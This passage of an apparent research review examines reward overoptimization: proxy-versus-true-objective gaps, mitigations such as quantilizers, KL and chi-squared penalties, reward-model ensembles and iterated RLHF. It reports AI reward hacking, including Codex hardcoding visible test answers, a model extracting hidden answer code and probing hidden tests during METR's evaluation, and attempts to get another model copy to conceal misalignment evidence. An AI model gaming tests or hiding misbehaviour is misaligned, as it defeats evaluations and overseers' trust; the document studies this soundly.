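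Nearly every model gets nearly full marks on the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores is close to 100% minus the hidden score. Saying that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore almost the same as saying that they write better programs. Zhao and colleagues also read the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The trend supports the claim that capability improves performance on the true objective, but it is little evidence of whether capable models are less willing or less able to exploit a proxy.

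In one exploit, a capable agent, OpenAI's Codex, was asked to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote looked up the answers in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

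More search did not reliably close the gaps, and in several settings it widened them. This is clearer in an earlier study by the same team, included with the paper, in which three leading models of late 2025 tried to speed up small GPU programs. The proxy was each program's speed when run alone, and the true objective was the training speed of a complete model that used the program. The share of tasks that improved on the proxy but not on the true objective rose from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of that rise may follow from the definition, because a task can count only once the proxy has improved.

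In these experiments, a more capable model tended to have a smaller gap, while more search with the same model tended to leave the gap unchanged or enlarge it. We would expect capability and search steps to change the gap in the same direction if both measured optimization strength. Greater capability lets a system do more with a given amount of search, including doing the task properly, so it seems to be a mistake to put capability on the same axis as n or λ.

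### When cheating changes the measurement of capability

Treating capability as a separate variable requires measuring it, which is harder when models exploit their tests. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

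METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

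The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success rewards something other than the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. METR (2026) estimates that 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and The Decoder reports that only five are designed to take 16 hours or more.

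So it would be hard to place this model on a chart of true performance against capability, because even its capability is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated an unusual amount, but METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### What differences between models can show

Comparisons between released models don't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and any training against cheating. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark in which reinforcement learning after pre-training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can also influence how often a model cheats, and Mazeika says that telling a model to do its own work sometimes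 helps.

Reward hacking rates also differ between developers by far more than capability alone could plausibly explain. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, IT Brew reports 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. The two tests roughly agree on which models cheat most, though their percentages aren't comparable.

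The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, after METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, may mean that OpenAI reduced cheating while making its models more capable, but Gray Swan and METR used different tasks. A cleaner experiment would train models of several sizes with the same data, rewards and instructions, then measure the true objective for each size at several optimization strengths. The comparison by Gao and colleagues comes close to this design, but it covered only two sizes and did not include agents.

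Even then, the researchers would have to be sure they could recognize cheating in the more capable models. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't rule this out.

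## What protection can extend beyond the strengths tested

Testing can't rule out every failure at higher strengths, so a developer can either keep optimization within the tested range or find some reason to trust the proxy outside it. Most proposed methods keep optimization within the range, and each gives up some possible gain. Collecting new labels as optimization proceeds moves the range but requires more human judgement. A more ambitious approach, from statistics, is to guarantee that a model fitted under one set of conditions will have limited error under more extreme ones.

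### A guarantee for shifts of limited size

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives the most explicit guarantee of this kind. The goal is to predict Y from X when the data come from several sources and future data may differ from those sources more than the sources differ from one another. An anchor is a variable A that accounts for some of these differences and that nothing else in the system influences, such as the place, period or batch of an experiment.

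Suppose that all variables have mean zero, and let r = Y − bX be the prediction error for a coefficient b. Let r_A be the part of r that a linear function of the anchor can predict. With two batches, r_A is just the average error in each batch. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[ (r − r_A)² ] + γ · E[ r_A² ]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ adds a penalty for errors that differ systematically between batches.

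By the main theorem, this quantity equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains every shift in a direction in which the anchor moved the training data, if its squared size is at most γ times the training average. With γ = 25, for example, the guarantee covers shifts up to five times as large as those in training. The theorem assumes that all relationships are linear and that the noise keeps the same distribution. The anchor may influence Y directly, or hidden variables.

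In one of their examples, the anchor is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a hidden variable H raises both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise
Y = X + 2H + noise

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares estimates 1.67 because part of H's influence looks like an effect of X. The table gives the mean squared error when an outside force moves X by a fixed amount.

| γ | Coefficient b | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 2.24 | Error, shift of 5 |
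|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Setting γ = 5 covers shifts up to √5, or about 2.24, and gives the lowest error of the three at a shift of that size. In exchange, its error is higher when nothing shifts. For shifts above about 3.5, the causal coefficient of 1 has a lower error than γ = 5.

### Optimization strength as an anchor

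Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed their method with batches and locations in mind, but it can easily be applied to optimization strength as an illustration. Suppose a team judges equal numbers of outcomes at λ = 0 and λ = 2, and predicts G from the proxy score. Each strength is one unit from the average of 1, so γ = 25 covers shifts of up to five units from that average, and nominally strengths up to 6.

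In the threshold example, where outcomes above 5 lose 20 points, the fitted line has a slope of 0.985 and predicts an average G of about 4.9 at λ = 5, where the true average is −5. If the theorem applied, the mean squared error would be at most 0.27 at any strength up to 6, but at λ = 5 it is about 198. More judgements wouldn't help, because these figures already assume unlimited data at the two tested strengths. A larger γ wouldn't help either, because it hardly changes the slope.

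The first broken assumption is linearity. In a linear model, moving from λ = 2 to λ = 5 has one and a half times the effect of moving from 0 to 2. The theorem does not allow for an offset that begins at a score of 5.

The second is that the shift doesn't depend on the fitted model. That holds for a change of location, but an optimizer moves towards whatever the current proxy rewards. Suppose the judged answers came from optimizing an older proxy that gave no weight to answer length. A new proxy fitted to those answers might give length some weight because the better ones happened to be longer. Optimizing the new proxy would then lengthen answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover that shift because the anchor never moved the data in that direction.

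Anchor regression could still help if the failure has already begun within the tested strengths. If length predicts quality well at λ = 0 but less well at λ = 2, a large γ favours features whose relation to quality holds at both strengths.

### Limiting distance and stopping early

The usual way to stay within the tested range is to limit the KL divergence with a fixed budget or a penalty. Gao and colleagues liken the penalty to early stopping, because in their runs it determined where training ended on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence without changing the curve. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why.

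Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble of reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

A KL budget also fails under known conditions. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get enormous proxy rewards with almost no KL divergence, and even with ordinary scores, behaviour can change in important ways with only a small divergence. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests setting the budget according to the amount of preference data, though the right value depends on a fraction nobody has measured.

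Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs no measurements of the true objective during training. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. For each step, the rule compares how much the proxy gains with how far the policy moves, where distance is the change in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Training stops once

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · (length of the proxy's reward vector)

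Below that level, at least one reward function within the angle θ of the proxy would fall if training continued. Above it, none would.

In the earlier example with a wall, the proxy's gain drops from 1 to 0.34 per unit of distance when the path turns upwards. The true reward lies 50° from the proxy. A designer who knows this angle sets the cut-off at sin 50°, or 0.77, so training stops at the wall and the true reward doesn't decline. If the designer assumes an angle of at most 15°, the cut-off is only 0.26, so training continues and the true reward falls by 0.50 per unit. A limit can also be too cautious. If the true reward is 10° from the proxy, a designer who allows for 50° gives up gains of 0.17 per unit.

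In simulations, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. But θ depends on the rewards of all states and actions, including those the agent has never reached. An estimate from the training range could miss a single badly mis-scored state outside it, so the rule protects against optimization stronger than that tested only if the designer's knowledge of θ already accounts for states outside that range.

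### Choosing less extreme outcomes

A quantilizer limits selection directly by drawing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, such as the answers of a reference model that people have found acceptable.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) makes the definition exact when scores tie at the cut-off by dividing the remaining probability among the tied outcomes in proportion to their original probabilities.

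Drawing at random from the top fraction f of the trusted distribution multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/f, so a small average error in that distribution stays small after moderate selection. In the threshold example, drawing from the top thousandth gives an average G of about 3.4, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. Exponential tilting to the same divergence gives only about 1.7, because it keeps favouring higher scores and puts a tenth of its probability on scores above 5. Best-of-1,000 also makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely, and its average G is about 3.2.

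Quantilizing stops protecting against a failure when f approaches the failure's frequency. With f at one in a million, the quantilizer's average G is −0.8. Choosing f therefore requires some idea of how rare the worst errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related quantilizing agent whose threshold the designer must supply. The paper leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust the threshold itself.

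Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The chosen apple is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it. They also ask where trusted distributions would come from. Ordinary human behaviour is one candidate, but it may contain few solutions to problems that people can't solve.

The cap is also harder to maintain over long tasks. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions separately, with f = 0.1, can make a particular sequence ten billion times likelier. To keep the original tenfold cap, it would have to quantilize over complete plans, which are much harder to sample and score.

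*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such methods are unlikely to be worth the lost capability, because weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. Another option is to limit the kind of optimization. In myopic training, for instance, the agent gets no credit for consequences beyond a short horizon, which removes the incentive to prepare an elaborate exploit. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with an overseer's approval, avoided some multi-step reward hacking.

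### Penalizing large probability ratios

KL divergence takes the logarithm of each probability ratio before averaging, so it is lenient towards a few outcomes that have become enormously likelier. Averaging the ratios themselves gives a stricter measure:

C = average, over answers y from π, of π(y) / π_ref(y)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is C − 1, though some researchers halve it. It leads to a simple guarantee. If ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on reference answers, then

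average error after optimization ≤ √( C · ε² )

The average error under π equals the reference average of the error times the probability ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the square root of C times the root-mean-square error under the reference, where C is the reference average of the squared probability ratio. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the bound on the error grows roughly with the square root of n.

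Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build an algorithm on this idea. They first prove that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most roughly

R · C* / n + √( n · ε² )

where R is the largest possible reward, C* is the value of C for the comparison policy, and constants and logarithms are left out. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger sample also contains more answers that the proxy overrates. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall really does grow like the second term, and add that the best n may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt.

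Their alternative gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (M(y) − τ) / β )

where τ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and β sets the degree of caution. This is the exact solution to maximizing the proxy with a chi-squared penalty. In practice, the algorithm draws n answers, uses them to estimate τ, and accepts or rejects further draws with probabilities that follow the formula.

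Under a chi-squared penalty, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose one answer in a million is a worthless exploit that scores 1, and all the others score 0.5. With a KL penalty and β = 0.03, the exploit rises to 94% of answers. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, it rises to 0.002%. Drawing more samples doesn't change either figure, but best-of-n with a million samples picks the exploit 63% of the time.

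Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall much below √( C* · ε² ), and that their own algorithm reaches this limit if β is set correctly. Best-of-n can fail to reach it whatever the value of n. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their algorithm's accuracy rose and levelled off.

The right β depends on C* and ε, neither of which the developer knows. In the threshold example, ε² is only 0.0001, so a team that judged 1,000 reference outcomes would almost certainly estimate ε² as zero and conclude that it needed no penalty.

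### What a correlation can guarantee

Developers may find it easier to estimate a proxy's correlation with the true reward than the size of its error. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that has correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, and uses the chi-squared divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy to limit the damage. For agents, this divergence compares how often the two policies take each action in each state.

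The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.
2. Write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W. The remainder also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
3. Optimization can raise the average of W by at most √χ², again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

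Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It covers heavy tails, thresholds and errors that depend on the true objective, and it holds at any strength if r is correct. But χ² grows very quickly. Under exponential tilting with normally distributed scores, it is exp(λ²) − 1, and the guaranteed gains in standard deviations are:

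| Correlation r | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | None | None | None |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.26 | None |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, optimizing a proxy with r = 0.5 would raise the true reward by 0.5 at λ = 1 and by 1.0 at λ = 2. The bound has to allow for the worst possible remainder, so a developer who relied on it would give up most of the benefit of an ordinary proxy.

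In the threshold example, the exact correlation is 0.99994. With that value, the bound guarantees a gain of 2.04 at λ = 3, where the true gain is 2.55, and guarantees no gain at λ = 4. This would be excellent protection if the team knew the exact correlation. But a sample of 1,000 reference outcomes would almost always miss the outcomes that lower the correlation, so the team would estimate r = 1, and the bound would then guarantee unlimited gains.

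### Ensembles and shared errors

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining five reward models' scores: the plain mean and two more cautious methods, the lowest score and the mean minus a penalty for the scores' variance. One reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the plain mean, and with noisy labels, best-of-n overoptimized the plain mean but not the other two. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized the plain mean, and by about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimizing the plain mean evidently moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this. Four or five reward models gave similar results, so larger ensembles would probably add little.

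Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data and on labels for factual consistency. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task. On ordinary held-out data, the models in each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

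Optimization revealed differences between the models that their accuracy figures did not show. When one model chose the best of several answers, models from a different pretraining run scored that answer considerably lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than those from a different run, which suggests that they shared some of the first model's errors. On two of the tasks, two models from different runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

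Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Optimizing for factual consistency made summaries too short, and optimizing for quality made them too wordy. An assistant trained to be helpful overused a few formulaic answer formats. In one case, every model in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

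Eisenstein and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than Coste and colleagues, whose synthetic labels came from a single gold model. Human labels may contain patterns, such as a preference for longer summaries, that every model learns from the same data. Ensembles also can't be expected to detect a change of regime. Five models that fit G = M perfectly below 5 may all extrapolate the same line above 5, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable.

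A diverse ensemble takes several pretraining runs, and the models in ensembles that need less compute share more of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one model with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models and needed a third as many passes through the training data. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that in an earlier comparison, ensembles that differed only in their output layers were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles with small trained additions inside the network. Models that share nearly all their weights probably make more of the same mistakes.

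### Moving the training range

Fresh labels are the most direct way to extend the training range. After some optimization, people compare answers from the current language model, the developer trains a new reward model on their choices, and optimization continues. Gao and colleagues used their fitted law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If optimization covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k, and the total gold reward is

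k · (d/k) · ( α − β log(d/k) ) = d( α − β log d ) + β d log k

Using k rounds adds β d log k to the gold reward. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add. The rounds don't change the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart, because they associate that loss with α.

Under the same formula, k rounds move the peak to k times its original distance and make the gain there k times as large. Four rounds would allow sixteen times the KL divergence before the gold reward declined. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, and they expect the formula to break down when rounds get too short.

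In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran an experiment with four rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against 70-million-parameter reward models, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each round, they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They varied how each round used the data, reward models and policies from earlier rounds.

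Retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, the versions that restarted from the original language model stayed above that level even at high KL divergence. Using the preferences from all rounds worked best, although the amount of training grew with every round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved apart again at high divergence.

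Starting each round with the original language model gave the best results, and continuing from the latest one gave the worst. After overoptimizing in the early rounds, the continued model produced less varied answers and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest model with its starting point gave steadily better results, but they didn't match those from restarting with the original.

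These results don't confirm the formula, which applies when each round continues from the last, the version that failed here. But the formula also divides one distance into short rounds so that new labels arrive early, whereas Wolf and colleagues let each round run long enough to overoptimize. A fairer test would collect labels before the gold reward peaks. For now, restarting is safer, but it gives up any gains from continued optimization.

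Enough new labels also have to arrive before a failure does harm. If an exploit makes up one answer in 1,000, a round of 1,000 comparisons will probably include it once or twice, which may be too few for the new reward model to learn to penalize it. The next round of optimization can then make the exploit common before anyone collects labels again. Shorter rounds reduce this risk, but people must then judge answers more often. They also have to recognize the failure. If they prefer answers that only look correct, the new reward model in each round will learn to prefer them too.
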